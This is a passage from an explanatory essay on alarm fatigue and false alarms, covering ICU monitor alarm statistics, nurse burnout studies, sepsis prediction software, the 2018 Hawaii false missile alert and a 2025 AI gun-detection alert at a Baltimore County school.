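A plant or ship can meet the first limit and badly miss the second. One alarm every ten minutes comes to 144 a day. A control room with 40 scattered alarms and a single burst of 100 would have 140 that day, within the average limit, even though its operators had faced a flood like the one in 1979. Daily averages are therefore a poor test of whether a crew could cope with an accident, and engineers need to count alarms in short periods after each upset.

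Neither limit would have caught the 52 alarms that were always lit at Three Mile Island, because an alarm that stays on for weeks doesn't add to the count of new alarms. Engineers have to count standing alarms separately and either repair the fault behind each one or change its threshold. Otherwise operators learn to ignore the alarms, as Zewe's crew had learned to ignore a hot drain pipe.

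## Intensive-care alarms and computer forecasts of patient decline

Intensive-care nurses work among alarms on every shift, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island faced one flood of them. Bedside monitors track heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the software detects an abnormal rhythm. A nurse can usually check such an alarm by looking at the patient. Newer software forecasts that a patient will become dangerously ill, and these forecasts are harder to check because the patient may still look well.

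### How many alarms a nurse hears

The most detailed count comes from the University of California, San Francisco, where Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units, with 77 beds in total, for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. That average seems to leave out empty beds, since dividing by all 77 would give about 160.

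At 187 alarms a day, one patient's monitor sounds about every eight minutes. A nurse with two such patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes, not counting pumps, ventilators and neighbouring beds. An ordinary shift in these units therefore exceeded the EEMUA 191 limit of one alarm every ten minutes for a control room in steady operation. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites higher figures from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, where a 12-day count found an average of 350 alerts per bed per day, and 771 in one intensive-care unit.

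Drew's team checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and found that 88.8 percent were false. The figure varied with the type of alarm. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, only 3.3 percent of alarms for one kind of slow rhythm were true, compared with 68.7 percent of those for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. A nurse who judged every alarm by the overall record would therefore trust ventricular fibrillation alarms, the most urgent kind, far too little.

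Even the true alarms often needed no treatment. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Only 168 were true, and in 93 percent of those the rhythm returned to normal before the patient needed treatment. About 12 alarms, or about one in 320, called for treatment.

Some false alarms came from weak electrical signals, and even a patient brushing their teeth can set one off. Others came from alarm limits that did not suit the patient. Patients with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, repeatedly set off alarms for a condition the staff already knew about. Drew and her colleagues recommended sounding this alarm only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops, much as a control-room computer can hold back alarms that follow from a known fault.

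### Where "85% to 99%" comes from

Papers on alarm fatigue often state that 85 to 99 percent of alarms are false or clinically insignificant. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, repeats the figure, as do studies from 2026. The figure goes back at least to an April 2013 safety alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. ECRI's *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013) describes it as the Commission's estimate of the share of alarms that do not require clinical intervention.

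Published counts mostly fit this estimate, but some fall below it. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) compared 24 observational studies. The share of alarms that did not warrant special attention or treatment ranged from 74 to more than 99 percent in adult intensive care, from 87 to 97 percent in children's intensive care, and from 64 to 80 percent on adult wards. The 74 percent figure came from the only study that covered more than one site, which is a reason not to dismiss it as an exception.

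The estimate is also easy to misread as the share of alarms that are false. Two older counts show the difference:

| | Mixed intensive-care unit, 298 hours | Children's intensive-care unit, 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 2,942 | 2,176 |
| False | 86% | 68% |
| True but unimportant, or set off by staff handling the patient | 6% | 26% |
| Clinically significant | 8% | 5% |

*Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* reports the first count, and *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports the second. In both units, more than 90 percent of alarms were nonactionable, although the share of false alarms differed by 18 percentage points. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which only 15.3 percent of alarms were false and 70.8 percent were valid. These figures may be consistent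 with the Commission's estimate, because a brief dip that corrects itself can set off a valid alarm.

Better sensors and software can remove false alarms, but reducing the true alarms that need no action means changing the alarm limits or adding a delay. Either change can hide a real decline.

### Ignoring, silencing and changing the limits

Nurses adapt to alarms in ways that sometimes show skill. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, interviewed 27 intensive-care nurses in southwest China. Experienced nurses could tell an alarm's source and urgency from its tone and colour, and they finished what they were doing before answering a minor one. One replaced fluids just before they ran out so that the pump would not sound. New nurses tended either to interrupt their work for every alarm or not to notice one right beside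 them.

Other adaptations are dangerous. One nurse had seen colleagues switch off blood-pressure monitoring, which meant no alarm would sound even if the pressure dropped to 20. According to KFF Health News' *Got alarm fatigue?*, the Joint Commission warned in its alert of staff turning alarms off, turning down their volume or setting them to unsafe levels.

In a study of a children's ward described in the 2016 systematic review, staff left 70 percent of all alarms unanswered for more than a minute, and 41 percent of those the monitor classed as a crisis. A slow response may be reasonable if the nurse can see from across the room that the patient is fine, so these figures do not measure neglect.

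The review found only two studies that tested whether more alarms led to slower responses. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses took an average of 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. Exposure to false alarms made no difference, so the nurses may have been busier with the sicker patients. Bonafide and colleagues found that the more nonactionable alarms nurses in a children's hospital had heard in the previous two hours, the more slowly they responded. This result fits alarm fatigue better, although nurses who had heard more alarms had probably also had more work.

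In a randomized trial in a recovery room, Rheineck-Leyssius and a colleague compared the usual alarm limit for low blood oxygen, 90 percent, with a wider limit of 85 percent. The lower limit produced 61 percent fewer alarms, but the incidence of genuinely low oxygen lasting more than a minute rose from 2 to 6 percent. Some of the alarms at 90 percent had apparently prompted staff to act before the patient got worse. The researchers calculated that delaying the alarm by 15 seconds would have removed about as many alarms, but staff would have detected sudden, severe drops later.

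Hospitals can remove some alarms with less risk. In one study, staff who replaced the electrodes on patients' skin every day had 46 percent fewer alarms. Fresh electrodes give a cleaner signal, so replacing them daily reduces false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive.

### Deaths linked to alarms

The Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. According to ECRI, 80 of them ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function, and the Commission considered such events underreported. Other counts are higher. Shah and Senapati's *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) cites 566 alarm-related deaths in US Food and Drug Administration records from 2005 to 2010. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) mentions a Boston Globe investigation that found more than 200 deaths over five years.

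These figures show that alarm failures kill patients, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because reporting is incomplete and the counts use different definitions. They also include failures with causes other than alarm fatigue. In a widely publicized 2010 case, a patient's monitor gave repeated low-heart-rate alarms before a fatal cardiac arrest, and nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. In another case, staff turned the alarms off after an operation and did not turn them back on, which either alarm fatigue or ordinary forgetfulness could explain.

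### Alarm fatigue and burnout

Burnout is exhaustion that develops under prolonged stress at work, with emotional detachment and a reduced sense of accomplishment. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses* (Wang, Chai and Fan, 2026) combined 31 studies with 8,219 participants and pooled results for eight factors. Alarm fatigue had the strongest correlation with burnout, at 0.55, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

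The correlation between alarm fatigue and burnout is less certain than the size of the meta-analysis suggests. It appears to come from only two studies, of 255 and 332 nurses, and their results differed so much that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.75. Alarm fatigue may therefore be less strongly related to burnout than work-family conflict, which had a pooled correlation with burnout of 0.49.

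Two other surveys found very different correlations. Zeidabadinejad, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*, surveyed 219 intensive-care nurses in four Iranian hospitals. Kwon and Kim (2026), in *Alarm Fatigue and Nursing Performance Among Hospital Nurses in South Korea*, surveyed 218 nurses, about a quarter of them in intensive care. The last column shows the square of each correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other.

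| Survey | Alarm fatigue and... | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, China | burnout | 0.55 | 30% |
| Zeidabadinejad and colleagues, Iran | burnout | 0.17 | 3% |
| Zeidabadinejad and colleagues, Iran | poor sleep | 0.23 | 5% |
| Kwon and Kim, South Korea | perceived stress | 0.88 | 77% |
| Kwon and Kim, South Korea | self-rated performance | −0.67 | 44% |

Among the Iranian nurses, 83.6 percent had poor sleep by the questionnaires' cut-offs, but only 42.5 percent had any alarm fatigue, so at least about half of the poor sleepers had none. The researchers point to rotating shifts, night work and the general stress of intensive care as other possible causes of poor sleep.

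The very high Korean correlation has a different problem. Five of the nine items on the alarm-fatigue questionnaire are about stress from alarms, so it overlaps with the questionnaire on general stress. Kwon and Kim argue that the two remain distinct, because one covers alarms and the other covers life over the past month. But a nurse who is having a bad month may well give gloomy answers to both, and also when rating her own performance, as the nurses in this study did.

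A survey that measures alarm fatigue and burnout at the same time can show that nurses who report more of one also tend to report more of the other, which could help a hospital find staff who need support. Such a survey cannot show which problem came first, because alarms may exhaust nurses and exhaustion may also make the same alarms harder to bear. In *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review of 13 studies, Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) report that nurses who are already burned out seem more susceptible to alarm fatigue.

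A third factor, such as workload, could also produce both alarm fatigue and burnout. One of the two Chinese studies found a correlation of 0.736 between workload and burnout. If workload were just as strongly correlated with alarm fatigue, and alarm fatigue and burnout had no other connection, the correlation between them would be 0.736 × 0.736, or 0.54, almost exactly the pooled figure of 0.55. The correlation between workload and alarm fatigue is an assumption, but the example shows that the pooled figure is possible even if alarms don't contribute to burnout.

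Surveys can also miss harm, because nurses who found the alarms unbearable may have left intensive care before the survey. These correlations also compare nurses' answers with their other answers, not with the number of alarms they heard.

Interviews give better evidence than correlations do that alarms themselves distress some nurses, because the nurses connect their distress to alarms directly. Nurses told Zhu and colleagues that they dreamed about alarms and heard them at home in bed. One avoided supermarkets and bars after work because of the noise, and another said many colleagues took medication such as alprazolam, a sedative, to sleep. But 27 interviews about alarms cannot show how common such experiences are.

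### Do fewer alarms improve nurses' wellbeing?

The best test would be to reduce alarms on some units and not on others, then compare the nurses. Hospitals have managed large reductions. In the eight intervention studies in the 2016 systematic review, one cardiac unit cut its audible alarms by 89 percent, and a children's ward went from 180 alarms per patient per day to 40. But the review lists results only for the number of alarms and the effects on patients, not for nurses' burnout, sleep or stress.

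The closest evidence is a study by Bi and colleagues, cited by Bråberg and colleagues. Nurses who were trained to manage alarms, including how to set limits for each patient, had less alarm fatigue afterwards and fewer false alarms. This is encouraging, but alarm fatigue is not the same as burnout, and newly trained nurses may answer the questionnaire more favourably because they know what the training was for.

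Fewer alarms would plausibly make nurses feel better, but these studies do not establish it. If alarms contribute only a small part of burnout, which is consistent with the Iranian correlation, even a large reduction in alarms might have little effect on burnout in a unit that remains short of staff. The risk to patients is a strong enough reason for hospitals to cut needless alarms, and they could learn about the effect on wellbeing at little extra cost by surveying nurses before the change and several months after it.

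### Forecasting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment can save the patient, but the first signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, have many other causes. Many hospitals therefore use software that calculates a risk score from vital signs, test results and other records and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

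A nurse who doubts a heart-rhythm alarm can feel for a pulse, but a forecast has no equivalent check, because a patient who will have sepsis tomorrow may look much like one who will not. Clinicians also learn less from experience with forecasts. Petrov knew 23 minutes after the missile warning that there had been no attack, but clinicians who give antibiotics to a patient who then stays well may never know whether they prevented sepsis or treated someone who would never have had it.

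Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, made an early and widely used system for predicting sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model gave alerts in 6,971 stays, and 843 of these involved sepsis. It therefore caught 33 percent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12 percent of the stays with alerts involved sepsis (its positive predictive value).

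Clinicians therefore learned little from the model. Before any alert, a patient had about a 7 percent chance of sepsis. An alert raised this to 12 percent, and the absence of one lowered it only to about 5 percent. A doctor who examined only the patients with alerts would have seen eight for each one with sepsis and missed two-thirds of the cases.

Some of the model's apparent skill may also have come from the clinicians. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and start treatment, and a model can use the record of those orders. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the Epic model did little better than guessing when they counted only the scores from before clinicians began to act on their suspicions. An alert that follows a doctor's own orders is therefore not an independent second opinion, though it looks like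 one to the doctor.

### Newer systems and trials

TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, did much better in five hospitals. Adams and colleagues (2022) reported that it flagged 82 percent of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of its alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those. This makes its predictive value roughly three times that of the Epic model, although a clinician's confirmation is a looser test than a later diagnosis. Among patients with sepsis, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. The comparison was not randomized, and these patients might have done better anyway, because clinicians may have been quickest to confirm the clearest cases or those on less busy wards.

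Two randomized trials from 2025 give stronger evidence that alerts can help patients. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi and colleagues introduced alerts in random order on 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with the alerts. An alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. A nurse can check all three at the bedside within minutes, so these alerts were much easier to verify than a forecast.

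Rossetti and colleagues, in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, tested a system called CONCERN on 74 hospital units in the United States, covering 60,893 stays. CONCERN looks for patterns in nurses' record-keeping, such as extra checks on a patient, which can mean that a nurse is worried. On the units that used it, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6 percent lower and patients went home sooner. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9 percent. The system may have saved lives by getting staff to move patients earlier, but the extra transfers also add to the work of intensive-care units.

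CONCERN depends on clinicians' suspicions even more openly than the Epic model did, but it differs in who receives the alert. A doctor elsewhere in the hospital may learn a great deal from a score that reflects a nurse's worry, even though the nurse learns nothing new from it.

Both trials measured what happened to patients, which matters more than whether each alert was correct. Even an accurate alert is useless if it arrives after the doctor has acted. Neither result shows how the alerts affected the staff who received them.

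### Obeying and overriding

Clinicians have long been used to overriding computers. PSNet reports that they dismiss the vast majority of warnings about drug orders, even those the software labels critical. Most of these warnings are unimportant, so dismissing them is usually right, but clinicians can get into the habit of dismissing important ones too. In one case, a teenager in hospital received 38 times the correct dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts".

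Nurses may have less freedom than doctors to override alerts. The Wall Street Journal's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023) describes a cancer nurse in California who received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. The nurse believed the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can also cause the abnormal blood counts that suggest an infection. The hospital's rules required a blood test unless a doctor agreed to override the alert, so the nurse took the blood. Petrov's protocol similarly required him to put the computer's readouts ahead of other evidence. The hospital's rule protects patients from nurses who ignore good alerts, but it also prevents nurses from overriding a bad one without a doctor's help.

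Clinicians who used TREWS were more positive. In interviews for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry and colleagues, 2022), they described the system as a partner that did not replace their judgement. They came to trust it through experience and expert endorsement, even without understanding how it worked. TREWS was relatively accurate and left the decision to them, so clinicians may feel differently at a hospital with a less accurate model or stricter rules about following it.

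### Time pressure and wrong advice

Clinicians often have little time to think when they receive a deterioration alert. *Stuck on Suggestions*, the 2026 paper, tested how time pressure affects pathologists when AI advice is wrong. Its 28 participants, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an estimate from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of them. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

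The researchers classed an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum needed for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's. Time pressure did not make this more common, as it happened in 19 of 280 estimates each with and without the countdown.

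The resulting errors appeared to be larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. There were only 19 errors in each group, and they varied widely, so the gap could easily be chance. Other results from the experiment make a real effect more believable. Across all the images, the experts moved about 48 percent of the way towards the AI's estimate when they had time and 54 percent when they did not, a statistically significant difference. If people in a hurry adjust further towards the AI's estimate, they will make larger errors when it is badly wrong.

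The 7 percent is a share of all 560 estimates, including many in which this kind of error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong alone. The rate must be higher among cases where the error could occur, so 7 percent is not the chance that an expert will accept wrong advice. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task alone.

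The AI still reduced the experts' typical error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But experts crossed the 25 percent line to agree with the AI in 67 estimates, and only 29 of those switches were from wrong to right. Advice that brings most estimates closer to the truth can therefore do harm near a threshold where a small change alters the patient's treatment.

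More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, which fits the evidence that expertise gives some protection on familiar tasks. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence in an assisted judgement is a poor sign that they have checked it. None of the images signalled an emergency, and a ten-second countdown only roughly imitates a busy ward, where the pressure comes from other patients who also need attention.

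## The Hawaii missile alert of 2018

At 8:07 on the morning of Saturday, 13 January 2018, during a drill, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent phones across Hawaii a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The warning told people to seek shelter and ended with the words "This is not a drill." The agency took 38 minutes to withdraw it over the same channels. The alarm had started with a person rather than a sensor, but the people who received it didn't know that. They knew only that a warning of imminent attack had come through an official system. Researchers were able to measure how they reacted.

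### A drill that sounded real

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the early findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) reports on the state's inquiry.

The midnight shift's supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill during the handover to the day shift, because a real warning would be hard to handle then. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the departing shift and was not in place to oversee it. At about 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the watch centre, posing as US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real missile, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between, contrary to the agency's procedure, it included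 text written for a real alert, with the sentence "This is not a drill."

The officer at the alert terminal later said that he heard that sentence but never heard "exercise". In CBS News' *Hawaii Worker Who Sent Alert*, he explained that a colleague had picked up the receiver instead of putting the call on speaker. The staff only pretended to carry out most steps of the drill, such as sounding the sirens, but they used the real alert software to send an internal test message. The officer chose the public alert from a menu that also contained the test. The confirmation prompt, which was the same for both, asked whether he was sure he wanted to send "this Alert", and he clicked yes.

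State officials first said that the officer who sent the alert had chosen the wrong option by mistake. He said he was "100 percent sure" the attack was real. Wiley could not fully assess this claim because the officer had not given the FCC an interview. He did note that the officer correctly remembered the words "This is not a drill," which shows he heard part of the message but does not prove he missed the rest. All his colleagues heard "exercise", and Oliveira found that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, which the officer denies. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the FCC's final report accepted the officer's account.

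The employee who sent the alert should have hesitated, because the agency had practised its missile checklist 26 times and no missile had ever come. But if he was used to drills without the sentence "This is not a drill", hearing it was strong evidence that this call was different. The supervisor had made the sentence useless for telling real attacks from exercises by including it in a drill recording.

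The officer also had reason to act before he was certain. Petrov could safely withhold his confirmation because Soviet forces could retaliate after an attack, but people in Hawaii would have needed every minute to take cover. The officer told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that the agency trained its staff to "minimize the time" before sending an alert (*‘Button pusher’ feels ‘pretty guilty, devastated’ over false missile alert*). Even so, he could have asked a colleague in a few seconds. McGinnis told a Senate committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because nobody else in the room thought the attack was real (*Hawaii False Missile Alert*, 2018).

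A second officer's approval guards against one person misunderstanding a message. It would not have helped if Pacific Command itself had sent a false warning, since both officers would have relied on the same call.

### Why the retraction took 38 minutes

The agency knew of its mistake almost at once, when the officer's own phone sounded the alert.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
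| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
| 8:27 | Staff discuss how to send a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | They reach the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which agrees with their plan |
| 8:31 | An official logs in and begins to write the correction |
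| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, television and radio |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped the alert from reaching more phones, but it did not notify people who had already received the alert that it was false. The agency had no message prepared for that purpose. Its planners had already seen the need for one, and Oliveira concluded that writing it during the previous two months would have prevented the delay.

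Staff also wrongly believed that they needed to consult FEMA before sending a correction. This delayed them by only a few minutes, since they first tried to call at 8:26 and the conversation that settled the matter took 45 seconds. They lost more time earlier, while notifying counties and broadcasters and answering calls, and later, in the 14 minutes between logging in and issuing the correction. Neither Wiley nor Oliveira explains why that last step took so long.

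The alert made the correction harder. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's small staff. No one there reported using the priority telephone services that the government provides for emergencies. The governor knew at 8:09 that the alert was false, but he did not say so on Twitter until 8:24 because he did not know his password.

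Oliveira also describes a possible case of shock. A colleague told the officer to send the cancellation, but he reportedly "just sat there and didn't respond", so another colleague took his mouse and sent it. Having just learned that he had frightened a whole state, he might have been unable to move, as Petrov recalled being for a few seconds. The officer disputes the account and says that everyone in the room, himself included, was trying to put things right.

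### The officer's account of the aftermath

Three weeks later, the officer told reporters that he had trouble eating and often needed pills to sleep. Civil Beat's *Hawaii Man Says He's Devastated About Sending Missile Alert* (2018) adds that he had sought counselling and his personal relationships were strained. The agency had fired him on 26 January. He had received threats and spent time in hiding on the mainland.

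Residents were relieved to learn that the alert was false, but he described learning that it was a drill as "a body blow". His later distress had several possible causes, including guilt, the threats and the loss of his job, and it is impossible to say how much came from the minute or so when he believed a missile was coming. He gave these interviews at the office of a lawyer who was contesting his dismissal and expected to sue the state, so he had a reason to emphasize the harm. The agency offered counselling to its other staff.

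### Anxiety in 1.2 million tweets

Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver of the University of California, Irvine, studied the public's reaction by analysing 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, posted from six weeks before the alert until 18 days after it (UC Irvine, 2019). The users followed local Hawaiian accounts, so most probably lived in Hawaii.

Medical Xpress' *Missile strike false alarm most stressful for less anxious Hawaiians, study finds* (2019) describes how the researchers measured anxiety. They searched the tweets for 114 words associated with anxiety, such as "afraid", "scared" and "worried", and scored each tweet one if it contained any of these words and zero if it didn't. The average score was therefore the share of tweets that contained an anxiety word.

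Warren (2019) reports in *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert* that that share had stayed at around 3 percent for weeks and rose to about 8 percent on the day of the alert. During the 38 minutes, it climbed by 3.4 percent every 15 minutes. The 3.4 is almost certainly in percentage points, because a relative rise of 3.4 percent would have taken the share only from 3 to 3.1 percent.

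Corrections on Twitter did not stop the rise, even though 35,000 users shared them. In a paper quoted by OC Weekly, Jones and Silver suggest that people either did not see the corrections or did not believe them. One user, still sheltering after twenty minutes, asked, "who knows who's right?" The doubt was reasonable because the alert on everyone's phone was official and no retraction had yet been sent to phones.

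The researchers also divided users into three groups by how often they had used anxiety words before the alert. Jones, in *A Big Social Media Data Approach to Studying the Psychological Impact*, his doctoral dissertation, gives these results:

| Anxiety in tweets before the alert | Change when the alert came | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +9.5% | 41 hours |
| Medium | +5.6% | 23 hours |
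| High | −10.5% | almost none |

"Settling" meant reaching a stable level, not necessarily the old one. The low group settled at a level 2.5 percent higher than before, which may be why the paper also describes anxiety as raised for at least seven days, although most accounts of the study mention about two. Medical Xpress reports the high group's 10.5 percent fall as a lasting change, but Jones reports it as the change when the alert came.

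The high-anxiety group's response surprised Silver, because earlier research suggested that already anxious people suffer more after a disaster. She suggested that a brush with death may have put their daily troubles into perspective.

### Words as a measure of fear

Some of the "anxiety" that outlasted the retraction may have been people talking about the event rather than feeling anxious. Someone who complained a day later that officials had "scared" everyone for nothing would have raised the anxiety score, even if they felt only anger. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, a study by Murthy and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that in early tweets people asked whether the threat was real or expressed fear, while in many later ones they blamed those responsible.

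Word counts are especially weak for judging individuals. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* cites low to moderate correlations between the emotion in a person's posts and their questionnaire answers. The word lists can also mislead. Jones and Silver took their anxiety words from LIWC, a widely used program. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* found that counties where people used more of LIWC's positive-emotion words had lower life satisfaction, the opposite of what one would expect.

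Measuring emotion from social media posts works better for large groups. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (2021) found that emotion in British tweets, adjusted for gender, rose and fell largely in line with a weekly survey of how people said they felt. This supports the overall jump from 3 to 8 percent more than the comparison between groups, which depends on classifying each user correctly.

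Another problem with the comparison is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. The low group consisted of people whose earlier tweets contained no anxiety words, so their score could only stay at zero or rise. A user who normally includes such a word in 3 percent of tweets, and who posted 20 tweets in the six weeks before the alert, would have about a 54 percent chance (0.97^20) of using none in that period and joining the low group by luck. The user's later return to the usual 3 percent would look like a lasting increase in anxiety, even if there had been no alert.

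The low group's lasting increase was 2.5 percent, close to the 3 in this example. The example exaggerates the effect, because some people really do use fewer anxious words than others, but it shows that chance could account for much of the change. The same process works in reverse for the small high group. Someone who happened to write two anxious tweets out of ten would probably write fewer later, even if their outlook on life stayed the same.

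Regression to the mean cannot explain the jump among all users on the day of the alert, since nobody had selected them for being calm. It also doesn't readily explain why the low group's score stayed above its new level for many hours before settling. But the finding that calm people suffered most is the study's least secure result. The researchers could test it by grouping users based on their tweets from the first three weeks and checking whether the groups drew closer together in the next three, before any alert.

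The users were members of the public who had to protect themselves and their families but did not have to judge the warning for anyone else. The study is evidence that fear can outlast a retraction, which probably applies to operators too, but it does not measure the strain of being responsible for the decision. An emergency agency should therefore not conclude from it that calm recruits would cope badly with alarms.

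### What people did

*Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) surveyed people about what they thought and did when the warning arrived. It found that panic was not widespread, contrary to McGinnis's statement to the Senate committee that the alert had caused "widespread panic". According to Science Focus' *Missile threat?*, most people turned to social media or major news outlets to check whether the warning was true. People often search for information before they act on a warning, which disaster researchers call "milling".

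The two descriptions are compatible if McGinnis meant fear rather than loss of control. Many people were terrified, and some wept or called their parents to say they loved them.

The survey is not a reliable measure of exactly how many people sought confirmation, because the researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email. People recruited this way are more likely than others to check social media in an emergency. Those who were ashamed of how they had behaved may also have been less willing to take part.

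Many residents also had little idea what else to do, and people who don't know where to shelter lose less by spending a minute checking the news. Air Force Times' *Hawaii wasn’t ready to handle missile threat alert* (2018) reports that a second state review, by Brigadier General Kenneth Hara, found that the agency's plan lacked clear details on sheltering and that the public had not received adequate directions.

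Television and radio were much worse than some other ways of checking the alert, because stations relayed it automatically, most of them within seconds. McGinnis explained that the system did not let stations question it. The warnings on phones and television came from the same click, much as Petrov's five missile reports probably came from the same sunlight, so seeing both did not confirm the threat, though a resident might have thought it did.

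In *Hawaii's False Missile Alert*, Michael Jones (2018), a retired physicist from the University of Hawaii, recalls suspecting a hoax or a mistake because he had not heard any sirens. The agency's checklist put the sirens before the phone alert, so their silence was a good reason for doubt, at least for someone close enough to hear them. During the drill, the staff had only pretended to sound them.

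### Would people believe the next warning?

McGinnis warned that false alerts "can shake the public's trust" and endanger people in a real emergency. DeYoung is less worried about this cry-wolf effect. In the University of Georgia's *Don’t panic*, she says disaster research has generally found that false alarms do not cause people to disregard later warnings. Her respondents, however, said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning.

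DeYoung says they had doubts because people wanted "multiple cues" to validate a warning. People can find more of these for a tsunami, such as news of a distant earthquake or measurements of the sea. Experience probably matters too, since residents know from the destructive tsunamis that have struck Hawaii that a tsunami warning can be true, whereas their only missile warning was false. If these are the reasons, people were judging each kind of warning by its own record, which is closer to calibrated trust than to a general loss of faith in the authorities.

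These answers are weak evidence about behaviour. People who say they would doubt a missile warning might still run for shelter if one came, because sheltering takes little effort and ignoring a real attack could kill them. Hawaii's residents had also received only one false missile alert, followed by a public explanation of the mistake, whereas hospital nurses hear constant needless alarms, which may slow their responses. The general finding that DeYoung cites may therefore hold for occasional false warnings but not for routine ones.

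She proposes sending official warnings through more channels so that people believe them sooner. This should help when a warning is true, but it would make a false one just as convincing unless someone at a second channel checked the facts first. After the alert, the agency began requiring two officers to approve every message. Residents who know about this change have more reason to believe the next missile warning than they had to believe the last one.

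## The school gun alert at Kenwood High School in 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, an AI system that searches security-camera images for guns sent an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Allen had been eating a bag of Doritos. Safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the school's principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to a police officer. Armed police then handcuffed Allen.

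### How the system works

The system, Gun Detect, is made by the Virginia company Omnilert, and Baltimore County's public schools introduced it in 2023. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the software examines footage from the schools' existing cameras and estimates how likely it is that an object is a gun. If the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the images and decide whether to forward them to the district. The software can only detect guns that are in view, so a pistol in a backpack will not set it off.

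Trained staff in Baltimore County Public Schools' Department of School Safety then validate or cancel each alert, according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). They notify the police if they validate an alert, and nobody should take further action if they cancel it.

Others receive the alert at the same time as these reviewers. The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper, reports that the Kenwood alert went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the county police. Principals get alerts about their own schools, but the district says it notifies staff outside the safety department only "for awareness purposes".

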